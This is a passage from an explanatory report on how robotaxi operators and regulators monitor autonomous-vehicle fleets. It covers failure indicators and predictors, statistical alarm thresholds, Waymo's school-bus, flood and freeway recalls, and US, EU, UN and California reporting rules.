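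With 200 stops reviewed from each release, the 95% range for the increase in false stops is a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6. The sample is large enough to show that false stops rose, but not exactly by how much.

Engineers can then quickly trace some of the false stops to a component by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings from just before each stop. If only the new detector reports an obstacle on an empty road, and the planner no longer brakes once the engineers delete that obstacle, the detector is at fault. If both detectors correctly report a parked car beside the lane, the cause is more likely to be in prediction or planning.

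A worse detector can lower the stop rate, just as a stricter braking threshold can. Suppose a different release overlooks faint objects. False stops drop from 150 to 60, but the vehicle also fails to brake in 10 of the 350 real emergencies. Both figures appear to improve, with total stops falling from 500 to 400 and the share of false stops from 30% to 15%.

The vehicle did not stop in the ten missed emergencies, so reviewing more stops will not reveal them. The fall in justified stops from 350 to 340 is also too small to notice, since an estimate from 200 reviewed stops has a margin of about 20 either way. The operator has to examine periods when the vehicle did not stop, for example by running the old detector over the new release's recordings and reviewing every object in the vehicle's path that only the old detector reports.

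### Indicators closer to the component

Measures of the component itself do not depend on whether the vehicle happened to brake. An operator can calculate several of them from ordinary driving without labeling every scene by hand.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | Count objects that one sensor's detector reports and another's does not | Objects that all the sensors miss |
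| Vanishing objects | Count objects that disappear in open view and then return | Objects that the detector never found |
| Prediction error | Compare each predicted path with the path the road user then took | People whom the detector missed, and rare errors that an average hides |
| Low confidence | Count outputs with a low confidence score | Errors made with high confidence |
| Unfamiliar input | Measure how much the sensor data differ from the training data | Errors in familiar scenes |

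Comparing sensors can give false reassurance. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, then out of 100,000 pedestrians the detectors disagree on 1,980 and both miss 10. If a tenth of each detector's misses coincide with the other's, they disagree on 1,800 and both miss 100. The operator would record 9% fewer disagreements, even though ten times as many pedestrians would be missed by both.

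Detectors tend to have trouble with the same scenes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, Kuhn (2022) compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only one. On scenes that a separate model had rated difficult for lidar, the camera-only detector scored 37% lower than on the whole test set. Kuhn suggests that one reason is objects hidden from both sensors. An operator can find some of these shared misses by looking at later images in which a hidden object, such as a pedestrian, has come into view, and working back to when the vehicle should first have detected it.

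A count of vanishing objects should exclude those that are hidden from view, such as a pedestrian who walks behind a van. It should also include changes of classification like those before the Tempe crash.

Prediction error is the easiest of these to measure on a large scale because the actual outcome is known a few seconds later. It is harder to decide which errors matter, since a one-metre error about a child at the kerb may be more dangerous than a two-metre error about a car in the next street. Accurate predictions can also lead to a bad decision if another part of the software misuses them, much as in Waymo's school-bus fault.

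Low confidence is a convenient indicator because the vehicle already computes it, but it gives no warning when a network is confident and wrong. *AutoAgent0* (2026) includes a simulation that fits this pattern. A monitor of the driving model's uncertainty gave no sustained warning, and the car hit a pedestrian in the lane. Three other methods, which checked or constrained the planned movement, avoided the collision. This is one example from researchers promoting one of those three methods, so it does not show how often confidence fails as an indicator.

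The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is more systematic but discouraging. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether the internal numerical summaries of an end-to-end driving model could reveal poor plans. In the main test, a plan counted as poor if it strayed on average more than two metres from a human expert's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the expert's path avoided. Novelty scores for the camera images and for the model's overhead map of the scene were "nearly uninformative". A monitor trained on labelled examples of poor plans did much better.

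However, a monitor can score well without detecting anything wrong inside the model. When the researchers defined failure as heading in a different direction from the expert, predicting it only from whether the car had been instructed to turn scored 0.795, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This worked because such disagreements are much more common in turns than on straight roads. Anyone proposing a monitor of internal signals should therefore show that it predicts failure better than simple facts about the manoeuvre do.

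### Predicting a failure seconds ahead

Researchers can train a model to find warning signs in recordings of past failures instead of choosing one indicator themselves. Kuhn did this with recordings from six months of test drives by BMW development vehicles on city streets and highways around Munich. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, some started by the car and some by the safety driver. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches in which nothing went wrong.

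Three models were trained to distinguish driving that led to a disengagement from uneventful driving. The first used the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn, and was 78.8% accurate. The second used camera images and was 85.1% accurate, and the third used the car's planned trajectories and was 79.6% accurate. Averaging their estimates raised accuracy to 89.1%. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined model identified over 86% of failures, with false alarms in less than 15% of the uneventful stretches.

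The planned trajectories suggest what the models learned. In uneventful driving, successive plans largely overlapped. Before some disengagements, the car repeatedly planned a lane change that it never made, and each new plan needed a sharper turn than the last. This pattern is a plausible sign that the software is not handling the situation well, and it appears before the car does anything unusual.

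Other differences may reflect the place more than the software. Before disengagements, the cars were slower on average and made stronger left turns. Left turns are harder than right turns on German roads, so a model could predict disengagements fairly well by recognising a left turn at a busy junction. A stricter test would compare failures with uneventful trips through the same junctions.

Kuhn treated the car as a black box, so the method predicts disengagements without identifying the component responsible. It also needs thousands of recorded failures. A fleet's software may change before it has collected that many, and a driverless fleet has no safety drivers to supply the examples.

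### What a 15% false-positive rate means on the road

Half of Kuhn's examples ended in failure. In such a test, if a model catches 86% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of the other cases, about 85% of its alarms are correct. Failures are far rarer in real driving, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

A car that averages 30 mph and has one failure every 1,000 miles drives for about 33 hours per failure, or 12,000 ten-second stretches, one of which ends in failure. If the rates from the test carry over to each stretch, the model catches 0.86 failures and raises 1,800 false alarms on average over that distance. Only about one alarm in 2,100 is real, and a false one occurs roughly every 67 seconds.

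In general, if *p* is the share of stretches that end in failure, *r* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp*/(*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 14,000 stretches.

The number of alarms would be a useless indicator for the fleet too. If failures doubled, the expected number of alarms per 1,000 miles would rise only from about 1,801 to 1,802. A predictor like this is more useful for deciding what to review, since the 15% of driving it flags would contain 86% of the failures. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would still have about 7 million flagged stretches each week, so reviewers could look at only the highest-scoring ones.

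More recently, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a monitor on data from further inside the driving software: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. The monitor uses the last ten frames to estimate whether the vehicle will collide within three seconds. They tested it in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in two situations: vehicles cutting in on a highway, and a junction where other cars cross and turn.

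Cheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. On the highway test, 2.7% of frames were dangerous, meaning they came within three seconds before a collision. The monitor flagged 47.0% of these frames, and 20.4% of its alarms were correct. Time to collision flagged only 23.1% of the dangerous frames, and an older monitor that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are flagged 30.6%. At the junction, where dangerous frames were more common, the new monitor flagged 76.3% of them, and 56.3% of its alarms were correct.

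The second part of EvoEye searches the simulator for situations the monitor gets wrong and retrains the monitor on them. This raised the share of dangerous highway frames the monitor flagged from 47.0% to 53.9%, but made little difference at the junction.

Requiring several consecutive warnings removes some false ones but also misses more collisions. On the highway, the monitor gave at least one warning before 81.3% of collisions, but ten consecutive warnings before only 34.7%. Even the 2.7% share of dangerous frames is far higher than in real driving, because a quarter of the simulated highway trips ended in a collision. If a car averages 30 mph and has one collision every 100,000 miles, only three of every 12 million seconds fall in the final stretch before a collision. At a 5% false-positive rate, the car would have about 167 hours of false warnings per collision.

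Detection errors in the driving software can also impair the monitor. On the highway, the monitor did almost as well with only the list of detected objects as with all four kinds of signal, which suggests that it mostly recognises dangerous traffic. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, that person is absent from the object list, the predictions and the plan, so the monitor has little evidence of the danger.

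## What sets off a causal analysis

A large fleet records far more unusual events than its engineers can trace to a cause, so the operator needs rules for deciding which ones deserve a causal analysis. A causal analysis is an investigation of why an event, or a rise in events, happened, down to the component, data or decision responsible. Engineers will spend much of their time investigating random variation if the rules are too loose, but a fault can go uncorrected for months if they are too strict.

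### Five triggers

A single event is enough to set off a causal analysis if it caused serious harm or easily could have. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation even though Waymo reported only minor injuries. Severity has to include the harm an event could have caused, as when a car drives past a stopped school bus on an empty street.

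Most hard stops and late detections don't deserve individual investigation. The operator investigates them only when their rate exceeds a threshold, which requires a reliable count, a measure of exposure and enough history to know what rate is normal.

Several similar events can justify an analysis before anyone knows how often such events normally happen. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise's unexpected braking, for example, followed three rear-end crashes. But people can see patterns in coincidences. If a fleet has 100 close calls a month, spread at random over 1,000 equally busy junctions, at least one junction will have three or more in about one month out of seven. Three recordings are quick to compare, however, and if the detector lost a cyclist behind the same kind of barrier in all three, coincidence is no longer a good explanation.

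An event can also set off a causal analysis by contradicting an assumption in the safety case, even if it caused no harm. Suppose the safety case assumes that a remote assistant looking at camera images can always tell whether a school bus is loading children. A single wrong answer shows that the assumption is false, and engineers then need to find out what else depended on it.

The last trigger is a report from outside the company, such as a police citation or a passenger's video. Outsiders see only a small part of a fleet's driving, so one report usually means there were more events. NHTSA (2025) opened its school-bus investigation after one incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already occurred. If the operator had no record of the reported event, it has to explain both what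 the vehicle did and why its own monitoring did not detect it.

### What the standards ask for

Two standards describe how this should work. The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that is working as built, which includes most errors of learned components. It divides driving scenarios into those known to be hazardous, those known to be safe, and those that nobody has considered yet. Testing before launch can shrink the last group but can't eliminate it, so the standard calls for developers to set up a field monitoring process before release. Monitoring should cover hazards that the developers did not identify, new "triggering conditions" (circumstances in a scene that set off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun on a wet road), and changes in the surroundings, such as a new type of road marking. The developer then assesses the risk of any findings and acts if the risk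 is unreasonable.

UL 4600 starts from the safety case instead. When a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, the developer should find the cause and fix either the vehicle or the safety case's argument. This covers some problems that a search for hazardous behaviour could miss, such as a backup computer that keeps failing while the main one drives normally.

Neither standard gives a number of events at which an investigation must begin. The operator has to choose one.

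### Choosing an alarm threshold

Suppose an indicator, such as emergency stops for no visible reason in one district, averages one event a week. If the events are independent, the number in any week follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* events is then e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 1, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 events are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%, so four or more occur in 1.9% of weeks even if nothing is wrong.

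An alarm threshold of four events in a week would produce about one false alarm a year for a single indicator, but about one a week for an operator that tracks 50 such indicators. Raising the threshold to six cuts this to about 1.5 a year across all 50, but it also slows detection. If the true rate rises fourfold, the chance of detecting the rise in a given week is 57% with a threshold of four and 21% with a threshold of six.

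Weekly thresholds perform poorly partly because they discard information. Five events this week and five the week before would be extraordinary at an average of one a week, but neither week reaches six. A cumulative chart, usually known as a CUSUM chart, fixes this by carrying the excess forward. The analyst keeps a running total *S*, adds each week's count *x*, subtracts an allowance somewhat above the normal rate, and never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 2,

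*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + *x* − 2),

and the alarm sounds when *S* reaches 5. Weekly counts of 1, 0, 3, 4, 2 and 4 give running totals of 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5. The alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single week had more than four events.

The table compares the three rules for 50 indicators that each average one event a week. The last two columns show how long, on average, the alarm takes to go off once an indicator's rate has risen.

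| Alarm rule | False alarms from 50 indicators | Wait after a doubling | Wait after a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more in a week | 1 a week | 7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 6 or more in a week | 1.5 a year | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Running total of 5 | 1.4 a year | 20 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

The cumulative chart detects a doubled rate three times as fast as the threshold of six, with about as few false alarms. It also gives a rough date for the change. In the example, the running total was last at zero in week 2, so an engineer would first look at whatever the company released around week 3.

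Twenty weeks is still a long time to drive with a doubled rate of dangerous events. An operator can shorten the wait by pooling districts, which raises the expected count, or by accepting more false alarms for the indicators closest to serious harm. For the worst events, such as driving past a stopped school bus, a threshold of one makes sense.

The chart also has to account for exposure. If a fleet doubles its mileage, an indicator that averaged one event a week will average two with no change in the driving, and a threshold of four will be reached in one week out of seven. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and spring 2026, so fixed weekly thresholds would have been out of date within months. Real events also often come in bursts, so the false alarm rate will be higher than the Poisson figures.

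### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall involved nearly all of these triggers. The faulty software release dates from 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA in the recall notice that it had found the event through its own field monitoring. Only later did it identify the event as the first known case of the fault.

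Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for the Atlanta incident that led to the federal investigation. The two reports may describe the same event, although the details differ a little. In NHTSA's account, the Atlanta car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off.

In October, Waymo's engineers analysed what the company called "increased rates" of its vehicles passing school buses that had their stop arms out. They traced the rise to the August software release, whose new predictions of other road users' intentions could trigger an older feature that moves a vehicle out of the way of buses. Waymo gives no exact date for the analysis, so it is unclear whether the work began before NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October.

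On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction immediately rather than wait for the next regular release. It also began analysing the behaviour's relative risk. Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The recall notice, filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. It lists 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

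Every vehicle already had the new software by then, so the recall's practical effect was only legal. It put the defect on the public record and allowed NHTSA to investigate later whether the remedy was adequate.

Thirty-eight days passed between the first known event and the decision to correct the software. That is quick for a defect in a conventional car, but slow for an event this serious that the company had found through its own monitoring. Waymo says its engineers identified the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of these events, which can only be detected after several have occurred. A full trace of the first event might have revealed the fault in September.

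The word "increased" also implies that the earlier rate was not zero. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine illegal passes by Waymos since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. At least some passes therefore seem to have had another cause. Fully correcting the August fault would have returned the rate only to its earlier level.

### The passes continued

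On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied on 20 November that it had recorded 19 passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, and that five had come after Waymo's letter. Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. Four days after the district's reply, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times and whether it had an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

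The rollout can't explain the later violations. The district told CBS News (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district's transport director recounted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that in early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24.

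Passes fell to five in the eight weeks after 20 November, but the drop could be due to chance. If school was in session for about six of those weeks, the expected number at the old rate would be nine, with about a 12% probability of five or fewer. The district's figures are therefore consistent with the correction either helping or doing very little.

One of the later passes had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January, an unoccupied Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was loading children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other cars also passed the bus during the same stop, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*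 (2026). Nobody was hurt.

In this event, the vehicle stayed put while it was unsure, as the November correction was meant to ensure, but then a person gave it the wrong information. A count of passes doesn't distinguish this event from the August fault, so it can show that the danger to children continues but not that a particular fix has failed.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB had added another school bus pass, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation. The agency was still investigating in November and had not announced a probable cause.

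NHTSA hasn't concluded whether Waymo's fix worked, but it has found reason to doubt it. In November 2026 it opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine what caused the incidents and could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

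Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this is weak evidence about the rate. In the nine weeks before the fix, from mid-September to 17 November 2025, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or 18 million in total. If NHTSA's count ran until autumn 2026, the period after the fix covers some 150 million miles. An incident rate one-eighth as high would then have produced about as many incidents after the fix as before it. NHTSA has kept its total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

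Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are a weaker measure than incidents, because somebody has to see the pass and decide to issue one. Few school buses run in summer, but there were still roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. In autumn 2025, Waymo had received 12 citations in seven weeks. If schools and police were still citing what they saw, a fall from 12 in seven weeks to none in roughly 20 is far too large to be chance, and would mean that later changes worked where the November change had not been enough.

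### A recall after one flooded road

Waymo reacted very differently to a flood in 2026. On 20 April an unoccupied vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. That same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later the Safety Board decided on a recall, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes.

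| | School buses | Flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 |
| Evidence in the notice | A rise in the rate and 12 citations | One event |
| First protective step | Software correction, from day 44 | Operating restrictions, same day |
| Decision to recall | Day 71 | Day 4 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 |
| Remedy when Waymo filed | Installed | In development |

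One event was enough to prompt the second recall because it contradicted a basic assumption, that the vehicle would respond safely to a hazard it had detected. No alarm threshold would have led to the recall, because charts of weekly counts are designed to detect change and the flaw, which took a rare flood to expose, had probably been there for years. The notice covers software going back to March 2022, so there was likely no earlier, better rate to compare with.

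The restrictions were an interim remedy. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Such restrictions protect only as well as the operator can predict the hazard, and weather data won't predict flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

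Waymo could have restricted its service around school buses in a similar way, and the Austin school district asked it to. The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The request covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so it would have disrupted service far more than avoiding a few roads in heavy rain.

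Waymo also compared its vehicles with human drivers. Its chief safety officer told Axios that they had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses. The cameras on all 519 of the district's buses now record a little over 7,000 passes a year, or about 190 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week were less than 1% of the total. If the robotaxis had been kept off the road, some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers who might also have passed a bus.

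This argument is a reasonable one about whether the service does more good than harm, but it is a poor reason to accept a known fault, because an operator can change all of its vehicles, whereas nobody can quickly correct thousands of human drivers. The operator also had narrower options than a shutdown. It could have kept routes away from bus stops at loading times, or temporarily disabled the feature that made waiting cars move out of the way. Disabling the feature might have created new problems, and engineers would have had to test the change first, but the flood response suggests that the operator could probably have changed the routes within days.

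### From the immediate cause to the process

The tracing methods in the previous section find an immediate cause, such as a wrong prediction. If the analysis stops there, the developer fixes that fault but not the process that let it through. So engineers also ask why the design allowed the error to have consequences, and why pre-release testing did not reveal it.

In the school-bus case, Waymo has explained how the new predictions and the older feature combined, but it has not said publicly why its tests missed the combination. Each of the several possible reasons would call for a different change.

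| Possible reason that tests missed the fault | Change to the process |
|---|---|
| No test had a vehicle wait long enough behind or beside a stopped bus | Add long waits, with traffic building up around the vehicle |
| The tests checked for collisions but not for illegal passes | Score compliance with traffic law separately |
| The team tested the new predictions without the features that use them | Test every feature that depends on a changed component |
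| A test failed, but an average over many scenarios hid it | Require certain behaviours to pass every time |

Engineers can often find out why testing didn't stop a faulty release by running it through the old test suite again. If every test passes, the scenarios or the scoring were inadequate. If one fails, either somebody overlooked the result or the release criteria allowed it.

The next step is to look for related faults. The prediction change could have affected other situations in which a vehicle should stay where it is, for example at a level crossing with a bus behind it or beside a fire engine at work. Nuclear engineers call this the extent of the condition. They also examine the extent of the cause, meaning what other faults the same weakness in the process may have allowed. This search matters more than usual for a learned component, because one change to its training can alter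 its behaviour in many scenes with no obvious connection.

The January event needs its own causal chain. Its immediate cause was a wrong answer from a remote assistant. An analyst would then ask what the assistant could see, at what image quality and for how long, and why the vehicle could not recognise flashing lights and extended stop arms by itself. The most important question is probably why one mistaken "No" was enough to send the car past the bus, since retraining the assistant would not change the design that allowed this.

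Regulators can push a company towards these deeper levels of analysis. On 3 December 2025, the day after the recall decision, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, with answers due by 20 January. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how Waymo first learned of each incident, which software version the vehicle was running, whether any system was degraded, and which factors caused or contributed to the event. It also requires video showing each vehicle's planned path and its predictions about other road users, synchronized with the camera images. With this video, an outside investigator could do much of the causal tracing independently.

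NHTSA also asked for every relevant test and its results, every relevant design change since March 2020 and the reason for it, the criteria by which a remote assistant may let a vehicle proceed, and the procedures that can lead to grounding the fleet. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to calculate the rate of illegal passes, and neither the citations nor the school districts' counts include it. An average of 1.5 passes a week would be a much lower rate if Waymo's vehicles met 1,000 stopped buses a week than if they met 20.

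### Checking that the fix worked

The natural way to test a fix is to check the indicator that revealed the problem. Its definition and exposure must be the same as before, and the new rate must be compared with the long-run rate. If an indicator averages one event a week and triggers an alarm at four, the week after a false alarm will on average have one event, 75% below the alarm threshold, even if nobody has changed the software. A team that installed a fix in between could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the fix.

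Engineers begin before the rollout by replaying the recorded events with the new software. If the vehicle still passes the bus, the fix has failed. If it now waits, that is only weak evidence that the fix works, because the engineers built it around these recordings. They can strengthen the test by setting aside some of the events until the fix is finished, and by varying how long the bus stops and what the surrounding traffic does.

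Staged tests with real buses have a different weakness, in that they include too few encounters to reliably reveal rare errors. A vehicle that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100 has a 55% chance of making no mistake in a four-hour session with 60 encounters. The December test in the Austin parking lot could show whether the cars recognised various models of bus, but it could show little about whether they would occasionally pass one wrongly in traffic.

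A staged rollout allows a fairer comparison because the old and new versions drive in the same city on the same days, but it is usually too short for rare events. Waymo's took 12 days. At the old rate, Austin would have seen only two or three passes in that time, too few to compare the two versions.

By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed eight school weeks afterwards with no passes to show that Austin's rate of 1.5 a week had fallen by at least three-quarters. A single pass would have raised that to about 13 weeks. On 5 November, therefore, the company could truthfully have told the district that a correction was coming, but it had no evidence from the road that the problem was solved.

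An operator can shorten the wait by counting a more frequent event on the same causal path. In this case, it could count how often a vehicle waiting for a school bus computes that it is in somebody's way, whether or not it then moves. If that happened 50 times for each illegal pass, a week or two of data would show whether the new software had changed how often it happens. This would verify only that one mechanism had been fixed. To find out whether buses are still at risk for other reasons, such as a remote assistant's mistake, the operator would still have to count illegal passes and trace each one to its cause.

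A fix can also do harm elsewhere. Waymo's correction stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way when it should remain stationary for a school bus. The older feature had a good purpose, so the operator should check whether its cars now hold up buses that have finished loading or block an ambulance behind them. It should decide in advance what result would count as failure and who would have the authority to withdraw the release. It should also keep the original indicator running after the case is closed, because a problem can return in a slightly different form. For example, Waymo recalled its vehicles over freeway construction zones in May 2026 and over closed freeway lanes that November. The November recall was one of two reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

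## Reporting duties and restrictions imposed before a crash

A robotaxi that enters and leaves a closed freeway lane without hitting anything produces no crash report. Waymo's two freeway recalls in 2026 list 24 such events, and on 11 November California barred the company's driverless vehicles from its freeways without waiting for a collision. The state had been able to impose such a limited ban only since April. The state's regular reports would not have revealed the problem because they don't cover this kind of driving.

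### What regulators receive

The main national record in the United States comes from crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA under a standing order, an amended version of which took effect in June 2025. When an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash, the company must report the crash within five days if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

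Companies reported 927 crashes in the year to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Only 218 of the crashes reported since 2021 involved an injury, and seven of those injuries were serious. The many minor crashes are the closest thing to precursors in the federal record, because the order does not require companies to report close calls or traffic violations. It also does not require them to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies describe what happened in each crash but need not establish the cause.

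Recall law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its product has a safety defect, even if nobody has crashed. Because the deadline runs from the company's own decision, the report can come long after the first event. The first freeway event in Waymo's June recall happened on 11 April 2026, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June, 62 days after the event. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both the June and July versions of the notice.

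California requires more reporting under its April 2026 rules. Operators must report stalled vehicles and miles driven and, during testing, hard braking and takeovers after system failures. The rules also extend the duty to send the state crash reports from companies with testing permits to all permit holders, who must use the federal format and keep reporting even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

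Since January 2026, police officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then request video and data on the vehicle's speed, braking and distance from anything in its path.

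The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers a broader range of reportable events, including driving outside the operational design domain and failing to reach a minimal risk condition, whether or not a collision follows. Manufacturers report the most urgent events within a month and the rest yearly, as rates per hour or kilometre of automated driving. The yearly report must also show whether the vehicles perform as well as the manufacturer claimed before approval, and how the manufacturer dealt with any new safety problems. This is close to testing a safety case with safety performance indicators, although the regulation doesn't use that term.

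The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service, and on the usual timetable they will take effect in early 2027. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 obliges the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road. Later regulations will specify which events companies must report, and the government has aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

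| Regime | Events without a crash | Amount of driving | Causes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | No | No | Description only | In force |
| US recall notices | Once the company decides there is a defect | No | Yes, but Waymo left the field blank | In force |
| California | Stalls; in testing, also hard braking and system failures | Miles | For system failures | In force |
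| European Union | Yes | Hours or kilometres | How the manufacturer resolved new problems | In force |
| UN rules | Yes | Depends on the final reporting format | Depends on the final reporting format | Adopted, not yet in force |
| Britain | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Planned for 2027 |

A driverless taxi that passes smoothly through a closed lane would not appear in any of the regular reports that the State Assembly lists for California. It has not crashed or stalled, it has no test driver to take over, and commercial fleets don't regularly report hard braking. The DMV would have to hear about it from a police officer, a road crew, the company or the news. Stalls used to be missing from these reports too. According to the Assembly's paper, they had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and news reports.

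### From a question to a ban

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It used this power against two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and both cases began with a crash.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Small rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to indicate wrongly that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit. NHTSA later accepted the company's fix as sufficient for the three recalled vehicles.

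Cruise's case showed why the DMV needed a measure milder than a shutdown. In August 2023, days after another state agency had approved round-the-clock commercial service, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to either leave the whole fleet on the road or shut the service down.

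The new rules add steps the DMV can take. It can send a preliminary information notice, which asks for first details of an incident, or a request for information, which asks for substantive ones. Ignoring a preliminary notice is enough for the DMV to take action. The DMV can then restrict part of a service by limiting the number of vehicles, the hours, the area, the type of road or the weather, or by requiring a person in the vehicle. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has corrected the deficiencies.

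Some problems can't wait for this exchange, and for them the rules define an "imminent hazard". The definition from California DMV has four elements:

- There is an operating condition, meaning something about how the vehicles currently operate.
- It presents a "substantial likelihood" of harm.
- The harm is a severe injury, or the worsening of one.
- The harm may occur unless the department restricts or stops operations "before an investigation of the risk can be completed".

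The definition doesn't require anyone to have been injured, or the department to know what caused the behaviour. It also makes no comparison with human drivers. The last element limits the question to the fairly short period between the discovery of the problem and the end of the investigation. A risk that would produce one severe injury in 20 years is therefore hard to call imminent, even if it is unacceptable in the long run.

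The DMV can also act on a more general ground, an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. This ground covers less severe harm and has no such time limit.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By the following autumn, it also drove on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

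In the first known incident, on 11 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its vehicles detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way, endangering passengers as well as workers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. A spokesperson told Reuters that the restriction was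 voluntary, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

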